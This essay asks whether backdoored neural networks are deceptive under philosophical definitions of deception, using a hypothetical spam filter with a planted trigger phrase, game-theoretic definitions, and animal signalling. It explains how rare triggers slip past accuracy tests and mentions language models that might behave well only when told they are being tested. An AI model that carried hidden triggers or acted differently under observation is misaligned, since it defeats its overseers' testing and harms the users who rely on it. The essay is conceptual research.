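# Whether a backdoored neural network counts as deceptive under philosophical definitions of deception

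## Backdoored networks and the question of who deceives whom

A backdoored neural network works properly on almost every input, but does something else, arranged in advance by somebody, when the input contains a particular feature. The people who rely on the network do not know about that feature, and ordinary testing tends to miss it. Machine learning researchers often call such networks deceptive, but philosophical definitions of deception mostly require more than hidden behaviour. They require a deceiver with beliefs and an intention to mislead, or at least something whose function is to mislead. Whether a backdoored network meets any of these definitions depends on details that the word "deceptive" leaves out, starting with who or what does the deceiving.

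### What a backdoor is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A company could use one to filter spam without anyone writing rules for what spam looks like. A program would turn each incoming email into a list of numbers. The network's first layer would multiply these by its weights, add up the products, and apply a simple fixed function to the sums. The next layer would do the same to the results, using its own weights. The last layer would produce two numbers that work as the probabilities that the email is spam or legitimate, and the filter would block the email if the spam number were larger.

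The weights come from training. The trainer collects emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and a program adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the human labels. Someone then tests the filter on sorted emails not used in training and counts the correct answers.

Training a large network takes a lot of computing time, so many users leave it to others. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examine the risks to a user who either pays an outside party to train a network or downloads one that a stranger has trained. The user does not fully trust the supplier, so they test the network on examples the supplier has never seen and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a target.

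Suppose the company's supplier delivers a filter that sends any message containing the phrase "tangerine barometer" to the inbox, whatever else the message contains, but otherwise works as well as an honestly trained one. This filter has a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, in this case the phrase. An email without the phrase is a *clean input*, on which the network behaves as advertised.

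Gu and colleagues write this formally by letting P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The backdoored network must reach the user's accuracy target on the user's own test examples, and wherever P(x) = 1 its answer must differ from the answer an honestly trained network would give. The spam filter does not quite meet the second condition. A legitimate message containing the phrase would have reached the inbox anyway, so the backdoor changes the outcome only for spam.

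The company's accuracy test does not catch the backdoor. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 emails, the company requires 98 percent accuracy and the filter sorts 9,900 correctly. None of the emails contains the odd phrase that triggers the backdoor. Even if one spam email did, the filter would make 101 errors instead of 100 and still pass. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes rarity in its glossary entry for "trojan", a near-synonym for "backdoor", because users would grow suspicious if the trigger occurred often in normal operation.

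Inspecting the network does not help the company's engineers much either. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally add a second network whose only task is to recognise the trigger, but the user usually fixes the architecture, so trigger recognition has to share one set of weights with everything else the network does. The engineers therefore have no separate part to find, only a long list of numbers much like the one an honest supplier would have sent.

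A backdoor case involves a *planter*, a network and an *inspector*. The planter is the person or organisation that put the backdoor in, here the supplier. The inspector is whoever tests the network or relies on it without knowing of the backdoor. Security engineers treat the network as an object that passes between the other two, and Gu and colleagues accordingly model only a trainer and a user. Calling the network deceptive treats it as a possible party in its own right, which needs an argument.

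### Two candidates for the deception

Someone who calls the spam filter deceptive could mean either of two things. They could be referring to its bad output, when it delivers a fraudulent invoice containing the trigger phrase. Or they could be referring to its good behaviour on clean inputs, the 9,900 correct classifications that persuaded the company to install it.

The bad output resembles a false statement, but a trigger that reliably produces wrong outputs does not reliably produce deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that "deceive" is a success verb, like "win" or "find". On the traditional account, there is no act of deceiving unless a false belief results. An employee who finds the invoice in her inbox may take its presence there as a sign that it is genuine, in which case the filter's output has helped to cause a false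 belief. But if the message is a crude advertisement for pills, and she sees what it is and deletes it, the backdoor has worked perfectly and the filter has misled nobody.

The good behaviour is an odder candidate for deception, because every one of those verdicts was correct. But people can mislead in similar ways. They can mislead without making a statement, as in an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Kant, in which someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. They can also mislead by saying something true that suggests something false. The company's engineer infers from the test verdicts that the filter will treat next month's mail as it treated the test mail. The inference is wrong for one class of messages, which a stranger can produce at will.

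The planter needs the engineer to infer from the test results that the network is sound. Gu and colleagues give the attacker two goals, the first of which is that the network should lose no accuracy on the user's tests, because otherwise the user rejects it and the backdoor never reaches the field. But a filter without a backdoor could return exactly the same 9,900 verdicts, and nobody would accuse it of misleading the engineer. If the verdicts mislead in one case and inform in the other, the difference must lie either in the behaviour that the test left out or in what somebody was using the verdicts for.

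Either deception can occur without the other. If nobody ever sends a message containing the phrase, the filter never produces a bad output, but the engineer remains mistaken about the filter for as long as the company uses it. If the supplier has told the engineer about the phrase, perhaps describing it as a leftover from testing, and she has let it stand, she is not deceived, but the employee with the fraudulent invoice may still be.

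### Who, whom, and about what

"Is it deceptive?" is therefore an incomplete question. It needs a deceiver, a victim, and something that the victim gets wrong.

The supplier planted the backdoor and is the easiest deceiver to identify. It knows about the phrase, knows that the company does not, and profits from that ignorance. It is harder to say whether the filter is also a deceiver or only the supplier's instrument. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes someone who receives a misleading script with instructions to read it aloud when a certain situation arises. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script, not the reader. Shkolnikov is writing about language models, which produce text, and he applies the same reasoning to fraud. When a person uses a model to write fraudulent messages, he argues, the deceptive aim belongs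 to the person, unless the model itself selects the misleading text for its expected effect.

The comparison with a person reading a script fits backdoors closely, because the instruction to read it in a certain situation plays the same role as a trigger. If anything, the comparison credits the network with too much. A human reader understands the words, might suspect their purpose, and could refuse to read them, so one might blame him as an accomplice. The spam filter has none of these abilities. A language model that handles sentences about plans and people is a less clear case, so a verdict on the filter does not automatically apply to it.

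A network can acquire a backdoor that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which networks acquire by learning false shortcuts from their training data. Its example is a network that always associates pictures of cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. The spam filter could also have acquired its backdoor by accident. If every training email containing "tangerine barometer" happened to come from one harmless newsletter, the network might have learned to let the phrase through. This accidental filter could match the planted one on every input, so anyone who holds that only the planted filter deceives must base the distinction on how the two came about.

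The victim varies too. The word "inspector" covers both the engineer who ran the test and the employee who opens her mail, and they may be wrong about different things. For language models, *ConfGuard (2025)*, a paper on detecting backdoors, sorts attacks by who sets off the trigger. In the older kind, an attacker does, and the victim is the company that provides the model. In a newer kind, the trigger is a common word that ordinary users type without knowing its effect, and they become the victims when the model answers with propaganda or misinformation. In the older kind, the person who reads the output may be the attacker, who is not misled by it.

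The victim's mistake is the hardest of the three to identify. The employee wrongly thinks the invoice is genuine. But if the engineer believes that the filter sorts about 99 percent of ordinary mail correctly, she is right. She is mistaken only if she also believes something stronger, for example that the remaining errors are scattered accidents that no outsider can cause on purpose. Perhaps she does believe that, since she connected the filter to the company's mail. But an engineer who had never heard of backdoors might have no view on the matter, in which case she would be ignorant but not mistaken.

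Philosophers disagree about whether causing ignorance counts as deceiving. Some call it "negative" deception, while others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, say that it only leaves a person "in the dark". In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) defines keeping someone in the dark about a proposition as intentionally causing them not to have a true belief that it holds. By this definition, the supplier has kept the engineer in the dark about the phrase. Whether he has also deceived her depends on how much she inferred from the test.

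Nearly all definitions of deception require an effect on the victim, usually a false belief. Stricter ones also require that the deceiver thinks the belief is false and intends the victim to hold it. The supplier of a backdoored spam filter easily meets both conditions, but it is doubtful that the filter itself has beliefs or intentions at all. Other definitions leave out the deceiver's mental states and instead require that the misleading signal has the function of misleading. This approach comes from the study of animals, and *AI Deception (2025)*, a survey of the field, bases its own definition of AI deception on that work.

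### Concealed behaviour and strategic concealment

Much of the unease about backdoors arises because they are hidden, and "hidden" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Concealed behaviour* is behaviour that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, whatever the reason. In *strategic concealment*, an agent withholds behaviour because of what it expects to happen if others learn of it.

A man who faints at the sight of blood might never find this out if he has always worked in an office where nobody bleeds. His employer might have ten years of evidence that he is steady on his feet. His tendency to faint is concealed in the first sense, because a definite cue would make him faint and nothing in his working day supplies it. But he is not hiding it, because he has no beliefs about it. Mahon argues in *Secrets vs. Lies* that a person cannot be keeping a secret without believing that he is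 keeping one.

Suppose a cashier takes money from the till, but never when the owner is in the shop, because she expects to lose her job if he finds out. Her record under observation is as clean as the office worker's, but hers is clean because she is being observed. This is strategic concealment, and it goes further than keeping a secret because she wants the owner to go on thinking she is honest. Mahon classes withholding information in order to give someone a false belief as attempted deception.

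The two people differ in what would change their behaviour. If the cashier learned of a hidden camera, she would probably stop stealing on the owner's days off too. The office worker would faint in front of a camera, a doctor or his employer, even if warned that somebody was watching.

The spam filter is like the office worker in that it does not behave differently during the test. If the engineer put "tangerine barometer" into a test message, the filter would pass it just as it would a year later. The backdoor goes unnoticed only because the phrase is rare. The supplier is the one who engaged in strategic concealment. He chose a rare phrase and kept quiet about it because he expected the company to reject the filter if it knew.

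Language models are harder to classify because their input can include text about who is watching. If a model behaves well after reading that a test is under way and badly otherwise, the cause might be a planted response to certain words, or it might be reasoning about being watched, more like the cashier's reasoning about the owner. The transcript can look the same in both cases.

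## Definitions that require belief and intention

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. By that standard most backdoored networks eventually deceive, but so do many things that people wouldn't call deceptive. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a white object that looks red in a certain light. If a visitor concludes that it is red, the object has caused a false belief.

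People also cause false beliefs by accident. In another of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books. Alternatively, Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Under the dictionary definition, she deceives Paul in both cases. Some philosophers accept this, but many others, including Thomas Carson, hold that deceiving is always intentional, as lying is. They use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether on purpose or not.

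Under the traditional definition, which Mahon labels D1, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This rules out all of these cases. The white object has no intentions. Steffi did not intend Paul to think of C. S. Lewis, and when she told him that there was no talk on Friday, she thought it was true.

Under this definition, anything that can have beliefs can be deceived, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. A deceiver, however, needs both an intention and a view about what is true. The supplier of the backdoored spam filter has both, but the filter may only be the means by which the supplier deceives people. Similarly, Mahon points out that someone can lie to people by typing false answers into a cash machine, but we would not say the machine is lying too.

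### Revisions to the traditional definition

Carson objects that someone can deceive another person about a question on which he has no opinion himself. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived her, but under the traditional definition he did not, because he never believed that his claim was false. Carson's version (D2) therefore requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Mahon thinks a defender of the traditional definition can resist this objection.

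Carson's definition requires that the deceiver not believe the false claim, while the traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that it is false. Carson's definition is about persons, for whom this difference is small, but the difference becomes large when someone extends the definition to machines. A machine with no beliefs does not believe that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, so it automatically meets Carson's belief condition. Only the intention condition then separates deceivers from other causes of error. Under the traditional definition, the machine would also have to believe that the invoice is fraudulent.

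A more common objection is that a person can be deceived without acquiring a new false belief. Suppose the engineer already thinks the filter is sound, but reads an article about backdoors and begins to have doubts. The supplier sends her another batch of genuine test results, and she stops worrying. Her false belief is the same as before, but she would have given it up without the supplier's message. D3 covers this case because it counts intentionally causing someone to persist in a false belief as deception. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2018) quotes a definition by Carson that includes both this revision and the weaker condition on what the deceiver believes.

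The next revision, D4, narrows the definition by requiring that the victim's false belief rest on evidence that the deceiver brought about. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England, he has intentionally caused a belief that he knows to be false, but it seems wrong to say that he deceived Ben. If Andrew instead writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires, and Ben reads it and is convinced, then Andrew has deceived him. In *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), Mahon arrives at a similar requirement by insisting that deception must involve the victim's own agency, which Ben exercises when he draws a conclusion from the book but not when Andrew operates on his brain.

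This evidence condition is controversial. Cohen argues that some ways of intentionally causing a false belief are manipulation rather than deception. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, which proposes a definition based on evidence, argues that such cases are even more common than he suggests. Others defend the traditional definition against these arguments.

The backdoored filter seems to satisfy D4's condition that the deceiver personally produce the evidence. The engineer draws a conclusion about the filter from its test results, and the supplier built the filter that produces those results. But the condition has a strange consequence for middlemen. In Mahon's presentation, if Andrew merely gets Ben to read a vampire book that somebody else wrote, he has not deceived Ben. Suppose a reseller knows about the trigger phrase, had no part in training the filter, and passes it on to the engineer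 without comment. The reseller has done much the same as Andrew, so by D4 it has not deceived the engineer. I expect many engineers would find that too lenient, which is a reason to doubt the condition.

### Ignorance and error

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defend a much wider account in a 1977 article on the intent to deceive. They call deception positive when the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and negative when the victim loses a true belief or never gains it. On their account, a person can bring about each of these four results either by acting or by letting it happen, which gives eight forms of deception. The examples below are mostly Mahon's.

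| Effect on the victim | By acting | By letting it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Convincing Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe | Letting someone read that your chief executive resigned for health reasons, when you know that the company forced him out |
| Keeps a false belief | Reassuring an engineer who has begun to doubt a backdoored filter | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
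| Loses a true belief | Distracting someone who forgets things for good when distracted | Not preventing the distraction |
| Never gains a true belief | Hiding the part of a newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Mahon's D5 adds negative deception to the earlier definitions, and D6 adds deception by omission. D7, Chisholm and Feehan's own definition, also drops the requirement of intention because they think people can deceive without meaning to.

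D7 is very broad. The office worker who faints at the sight of blood, and has never found this out, allows his employer to go on without a true belief about him, so under D7 he has been deceiving his employer for ten years. D7 can easily count a backdoored network as deceptive too, at least if its phrase "another person" does not restrict deceivers to persons. But it would also count a network that picked up its odd behaviour by accident, so it cannot support the claim that a planted backdoor is especially deceptive.

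The dispute over negative deception is harder to settle. Mahon replies to Chisholm and Feehan that ignorance and error are different states. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and Mahon argues that making a person ignorant is likewise different from deceiving them. His example is the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. The clients lose true beliefs, but in Mahon's view the company does not deceive them by doing this. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas do not use the word "deception" for hiding the truth.

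Lynch (2009), in *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, uses the shell game as a counterexample to the view that deception requires a false belief. A con man puts a penny under one of three shells, moves them around, and distracts the player so that she loses track. She is typically just confused, with no belief about where the penny is, so she guesses. Lynch thinks the con man has still deceived her, because he has turned the odds in his favour. Lynch concludes that to deceive is to wilfully cause someone to be ignorant or in error about something. He counts anything a person does from a motive as wilful, even if they are unaware of the motive.

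The shell game may not show as much as Lynch thinks. The player probably does falsely believe that she can follow the penny if she watches carefully, and the con man encourages this belief. If she knew the game was crooked and played for fun, it would be much less clear that he deceived her when she lost track of the shell.

Chisholm and Feehan's account also has trouble with ordinary silence. Under D6, a passenger who chats with a stranger on a plane without mentioning his salary is a deceiver, because he deliberately lets her go on without a true belief. Mahon calls this reticence. The passenger and the stranger both know that people don't tell strangers such things, and his salary is irrelevant to the conversation. The supplier can't defend its silence this way, because a phrase that lets any message through is obviously relevant to the sale of a spam filter. If the supplier keeps quiet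 about the phrase, Mahon would say that it is at least keeping a secret. But he distinguishes keeping a secret from deceiving, and he reserves "concealment" for a form of deception. A behaviour that tests fail to reveal need not involve concealment in his sense.

Whether the supplier has deceived an engineer who has never heard of backdoors depends heavily on whether negative deception counts. If it does, the supplier has deceived her simply by keeping the phrase from her. If Mahon is right that it doesn't, she must have a false belief to have been deceived. She may have a general one that she has never put into words, such as that the filter has no exceptions of this kind, but it is hard to be sure.

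The same difficulty arises for most kinds of hidden behaviour. A network has too many possible triggers for an inspector to have an opinion about every behaviour it might have. A testing report stating that the network has no hidden behaviours might remove the difficulty, because an inspector who signed the report presumably believed this.

### What would count as a belief in a machine

For all of these definitions except D7, it matters whether the network itself has intentions, and for several, its beliefs matter too. Philosophers disagree about what it takes even for a human to believe something. Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes the two main accounts and how each could apply to AI.

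According to *representationalism*, believing that the shop is open means having an internal representation of that fact which functions as a belief, for example by tracking whether the shop is open. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a sentence in an inner language of thought as an example of such a representation. According to *interpretationism*, a woman believes that the shop is open if attributing that belief to her, along with some desires and a degree of rationality, best explains what she does. If she picks up a shopping bag and walks to the shop, the belief explains this well. Some interpretationists consider only behaviour, while others also allow evidence about internal processes.

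Both accounts give little reason to think the spam filter has the beliefs and intentions that these definitions require. Its inputs are emails, and it has no apparent use for a representation of what the engineer thinks. We can predict its behaviour exactly by saying that it delivers any message containing the phrase, which is also a simpler explanation than saying that it wants her to trust it.

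Philosophers disagree much more about language models. Some interpretationists argue that people already explain these models well in terms of what they understand and want, and that this is more useful than describing their weights and predicted words. Critics reply that the models' behaviour is too unstable to support such explanations, or that any beliefs belong to a character the model is playing. Smith and colleagues describe a practical problem for experiments. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the text it is given, and it may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, so an experimenter who wants to change only what the model believes may change its role instead. Representationalists look inside the model for patterns of activity that track truth, but they disagree about what such a pattern must do to count as a belief.

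### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids much of this dispute by defining belief and intention through behaviour. It represents a game as a diagram whose arrows show what causes what and what each player can observe. It equates belief with what philosophers call *acceptance*. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for choosing as it did, which is tested by asking whether it would have chosen differently had the effect already been guaranteed.

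Their main example is a war game between two armies, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or does not attack a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

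In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but would score only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The target learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it holds back, which scores 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for attacking.

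Suppose that the signaller is weak. The target acts exactly as it would if it knew that the signaller was strong. For the counterfactual part of the test, Ward and colleagues imagine a version of the game in which the target can see the signaller's strength. In that version, it would attack a weak signaller. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The test for intention is similar. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller could retreat and score 3 instead of 2. It defends only because defending prevents the attack, so it intends to influence the target's decision.

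Ward and colleagues hold that a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the signaller does not believe it. Like Carson's, the last condition requires only that the signaller lack the belief, not that it believe the proposition is false. A signaller that defends whether it is strong or weak satisfies this condition, because its behaviour does not respond to the proposition. The definition also excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in because he wrongly thinks it was in does not deceive the player, and neither does a submarine whose truthful message about a minefield becomes garbled on the way.

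The definition still gives some odd results. A strong signaller would also defend if it were weak, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong, although it can see that it is. This does not matter in the war game, because nobody has a false belief when the signaller is strong. But it illustrates why, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

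The test also implies that the engineer falsely believes no outsider can get spam through the filter at will. She installs the filter, as she would if she knew this to be true, and would have rejected it had she known it to be false. She therefore counts as believing it even if she has never heard of backdoors or considered the question. Because the test treats ignorance as false belief whenever the hidden fact would have changed the decision, it makes Mahon's reply to Chisholm and Feehan much weaker. Ward and colleagues think acceptance is the right notion for agents that have reasons to influence each other's behaviour, but it will not satisfy someone who cares about what the engineer actually thought.

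By this definition, the supplier deceives the engineer. It kept the filter accurate on clean inputs in order to get it installed, and would not have needed to if the company had already been bound to install whatever arrived. The definition can be applied to the filter by treating it as an agent whose decisions are its verdicts. If the engineer had signed the contract before running her test, the filter would still have sorted every email the same way. It did not sort them in order to influence her decision, so by this definition it does not deceive her.

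This verdict depends entirely on intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward and colleagues' definition to algorithms and leaves intention out. It counts an algorithm as deceptive if its operation causes a target to accept a false proposition as true, while the algorithm does not operate as though the proposition were true. The spam filter meets this definition. Its correct classifications lead the engineer to accept that outsiders cannot get spam through at will, but it does not operate as though that were true, because it delivers every message that contains the phrase. A filter that learned the same exception by accident also qualifies, and ordinary software with a bug that testing missed might too.

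### States that can be recombined

Thormann keeps more of the traditional definition but makes its components less demanding. He replaces beliefs and desires with "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" (the "g" stands for "generalised"). These must meet two conditions, but their owner need not have a mind or be conscious.

One condition is that a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. They have this function if they exist because a designer wanted them to work this way, or because working this way was useful in training or some other selection process. A state can therefore have this function and still fail to perform it on a particular occasion, which allows for false g-beliefs.

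The other condition is that g-beliefs and g-desires can be recombined. The entity must be able to have the same g-desire with a different g-belief, and the same g-belief with a different g-desire, and each change must lead to different behaviour. The cashier who steals only when the shop's owner is out meets this condition. When she believes he is in the shop and wants to keep her job, she leaves the till alone. If she still wants the job but believes he has gone home, she steals. If she believes he is in the shop but no longer cares about the job, she may steal in front of him. The office worker's fainting fails the condition because his beliefs and desires don't affect whether he faints.

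Thormann uses simpler things to show what does and doesn't have g-beliefs and g-desires. A table has four legs to keep it steady so that people can sit at it, but it cannot remove a leg if someone would prefer that nobody sat there, so it has no g-desires. An animal's warning call both signals that a predator is near and prompts flight. If the call always triggers the same response, it combines information and instruction inseparably in a single state, so it also fails the condition. A thermostat meets the condition because its reading and its target can vary separately, and their combination determines whether it turns the heating on or off. However, its g-beliefs and g-desires are only about temperature.

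The condition distinguishes the spam filter from its backdoor. Suppose the company can adjust how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. The filter now resembles the thermostat, because its estimate of how suspicious a message looks can vary independently of the strictness setting. But a message containing "tangerine barometer" reaches the inbox at every setting. The backdoor is a fixed link from a stimulus to a response, and changing anything that resembles a desire does not affect it.

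Thormann's definition also requires states about other agents, so even a thermostat with a much larger vocabulary would not be a deceiver. An entity *strategically deceives* an agent if three conditions hold. First, its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe something false, or prevents the agent from g-believing the truth. Second, the entity g-believes that the claim in question is false. Third, its behaviour results from a g-desire that the agent be misled, or not learn the truth, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve that.

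With this definition, Thormann takes a side in both earlier disputes. He includes prevention, so he agrees with Chisholm and Feehan that keeping someone ignorant can be deception. He also requires the entity to g-believe that the claim is false, which keeps the traditional condition that Carson weakened. In one of his examples, a language model has learned from mistaken forum posts that a seahorse emoji exists, and it represents this as true. When a user asks, the model tells her that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts. It has misled her but has not strategically deceived her, because it answered in line with its g-beliefs.

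Smith and colleagues draw a related distinction between strategic and conditioned deception. Strategic deception is systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. Conditioned deception is a misleading response that does not depend on what the other party believes, as when an opossum plays dead out of fear. Thormann's recombination condition gives one way to tell the two apart, and it does not require anything like human versatility. He imagines an AI trained on a game that allows bluffing. The AI has learned which moves will make its opponent believe which things, and it picks its moves accordingly. It could deceive only about that game, but it would deceive strategically.

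Thormann concedes that his definition does not suit beings with genuine beliefs and desires, because a person's unintentional behaviour might satisfy it. He also thinks the evidence does not yet settle whether g-beliefs about users' beliefs guide what current language models say. A system that satisfied the definition would still lack much of what people usually attribute to a liar, such as awareness of what it was doing, so the definition may not settle whether the system is to blame.

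The recombination condition does not rule out every backdoored network either. A trigger might only switch on a fixed response, as in the spam filter. But whoever plants the backdoor could, in principle, make the trigger switch on something like a g-desire, such as getting the user to believe that a certain company is trustworthy. The trigger would produce the g-desire automatically. After that, the model might find out what the user already knows, choose arguments to suit her, and drop the ones she sees through. Similarly, a man may feel an involuntary surge of jealousy whenever he sees a particular rival, and then lie to him with great care.

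## Fireflies: deception as a function, without intention

Biologists call some fireflies deceptive without claiming that fireflies have beliefs about what other fireflies believe. In many species, a flying male flashes, and a female of his species that is ready to mate flashes back. Females of the genus *Photuris* prey on males of another genus, *Photinus*, by answering their flashes as a *Photinus* female would and eating the males that approach.

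The female's answer can be explained as a fixed response to a cue. The male's flash triggers it much as "tangerine barometer" triggers the spam filter's backdoor. Even if she answered each of several prey species differently, she would have several fixed responses, not a plan. She therefore doesn't meet the traditional definition of deception, and probably doesn't meet Thormann's looser one either, which requires belief-like and desire-like states that can recombine. Yet Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think she obviously deceives the males, and take this as a reason to look for another definition.

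Artiga and Paternotte describe a dilemma. A definition of deception that doesn't require intention has trouble distinguishing deception from error, but requiring intention excludes fireflies. Philosophers who write about people mostly accept that exclusion. Artiga and Paternotte want a single definition that covers both people and fireflies, because they think a definition should, other things being equal, count as deception whatever scientists and ordinary speakers agree in calling deception. Someone could reply that biologists use "deceive" as shorthand, as when they call genes "selfish". The argument from monkeys is harder to answer. It is often unclear whether a monkey that gives a false alarm means to mislead the others, so a definition that requires intention leaves researchers unable to classify the alarm even when they understand exactly how it affects the group.

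### Misinformation that pays the sender

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of deception that doesn't require intention. It uses a *signalling game*, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal. The receiver then acts, and each side's payoff depends on the state and the action.

Suppose a male firefly has flashed over a patch of grass that may hold a mate, a predator, or neither. The numbers below are invented.

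| What is in the grass | Probability before any answer | Chance that it answers | Probability after an answering flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Predator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

An answer comes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. Mates account for 0.45 of that, so the probability that an answer came from a mate is 0.45 / 0.54, or about 0.83. The probability that it came from a predator is 0.09 / 0.54, or about 0.17.

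Skyrms measures how much information a signal *m* carries about a state *q* by comparing the two probabilities:

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) )

The result is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it leaves it unchanged. Here the flash multiplies the probabilities of "mate" and "predator" by five thirds each, so it carries about 0.74 bits about each state.

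For Skyrms, a signal carries *misinformation* if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does. A predator's flash misinforms the male by raising the probability of a mate from 0.5 to 0.83. It also partly informs him, because it correctly raises the probability of a predator from 0.1 to 0.17 and rules out an empty patch.

Misinformation isn't enough for deception, because a real mate's flash also carries some, by raising the probability of a predator when none is there. Skyrms therefore adds that the sender must systematically gain and the receiver systematically lose, compared with what each would get if the receiver knew the true state and did what was best for himself. Suppose mating is worth 10 to the male, being eaten is worth −20, and staying away is worth 0. After a flash, approaching is worth 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 20, or about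 5 on average, so he approaches. With full knowledge, he would still have approached a mate but stayed away from a predator. Only the predator's flash is deceptive, because she gains a meal and he loses his life.

The trick works only while predators are fairly rare. With these payoffs, a male does better to ignore all answers once predators are more than half as common as mates.

The engineer's accuracy test has the same structure. Suppose that half the filters on the market are sound, a tenth have backdoors, and the rest are inaccurate. Sound and backdoored filters pass her test nine times in ten, and inaccurate ones never pass. A pass raises the probability that her filter is sound from 0.5 to 0.83, but it also raises the probability that it has a backdoor from 0.1 to 0.17, because the test screens out only the inaccurate filters. If the filter has a backdoor, the supplier gains when the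 engineer installs it. The filter has no payoff in any obvious sense, so under Skyrms's definition the deceiver seems to be the supplier.

### What the flash is for

Artiga and Paternotte object that deception requires neither a signal nor a benefit to the deceiver. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed, and a predator that swims past it for that reason seems to be deceived. But on a common definition, something is a signal only if the receiver's response to it has also evolved, and the predator's response to apparent seaweed is not an evolved response to sea dragons.

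Their objection to the profit condition starts from white lies, which often help the person who hears them and sometimes leave the teller worse off. They also cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, Yeroen deceived him, whether or not Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

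They also imagine a monkey that can detect a stealthy predator the rest of its group cannot, and that gives the group's existing alarm call for a different predator. The call misinforms the others but helps them, because fleeing in a way that suits the wrong animal is still better than staying put. It harms the caller, because the noise draws the real predator towards it. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they have found no real case like this in nature, so the argument depends on whether readers share the intuition that the call is deceptive. Some will probably say that the monkey is just warning its group with the best call it has.

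But without the profit condition, a definition needs another way to separate deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte use the idea of a function. On the *etiological* account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. For an artefact, the designer's intention takes the place of natural selection. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone made it for that, even if no one ever uses it.

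On their definition, a signal, body shape or piece of behaviour is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another and succeeds in doing so. *Photuris* females flash as they do because males mistook their ancestors' flashes for those of mates, and the ancestors that ate those males left more offspring. A flash that no male sees still has the function of misleading males, but it deceives nobody.

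The same definition does not count mistakes as deception. A tufted capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms its group, but capuchins have alarm calls because past calls warned of real predators often enough. Subordinate capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and lets the callers get at food. These calls sound like the honest ones, so their misleading function must come from something other than that history, perhaps from the caller's intention or from its having learned that calling brings food.

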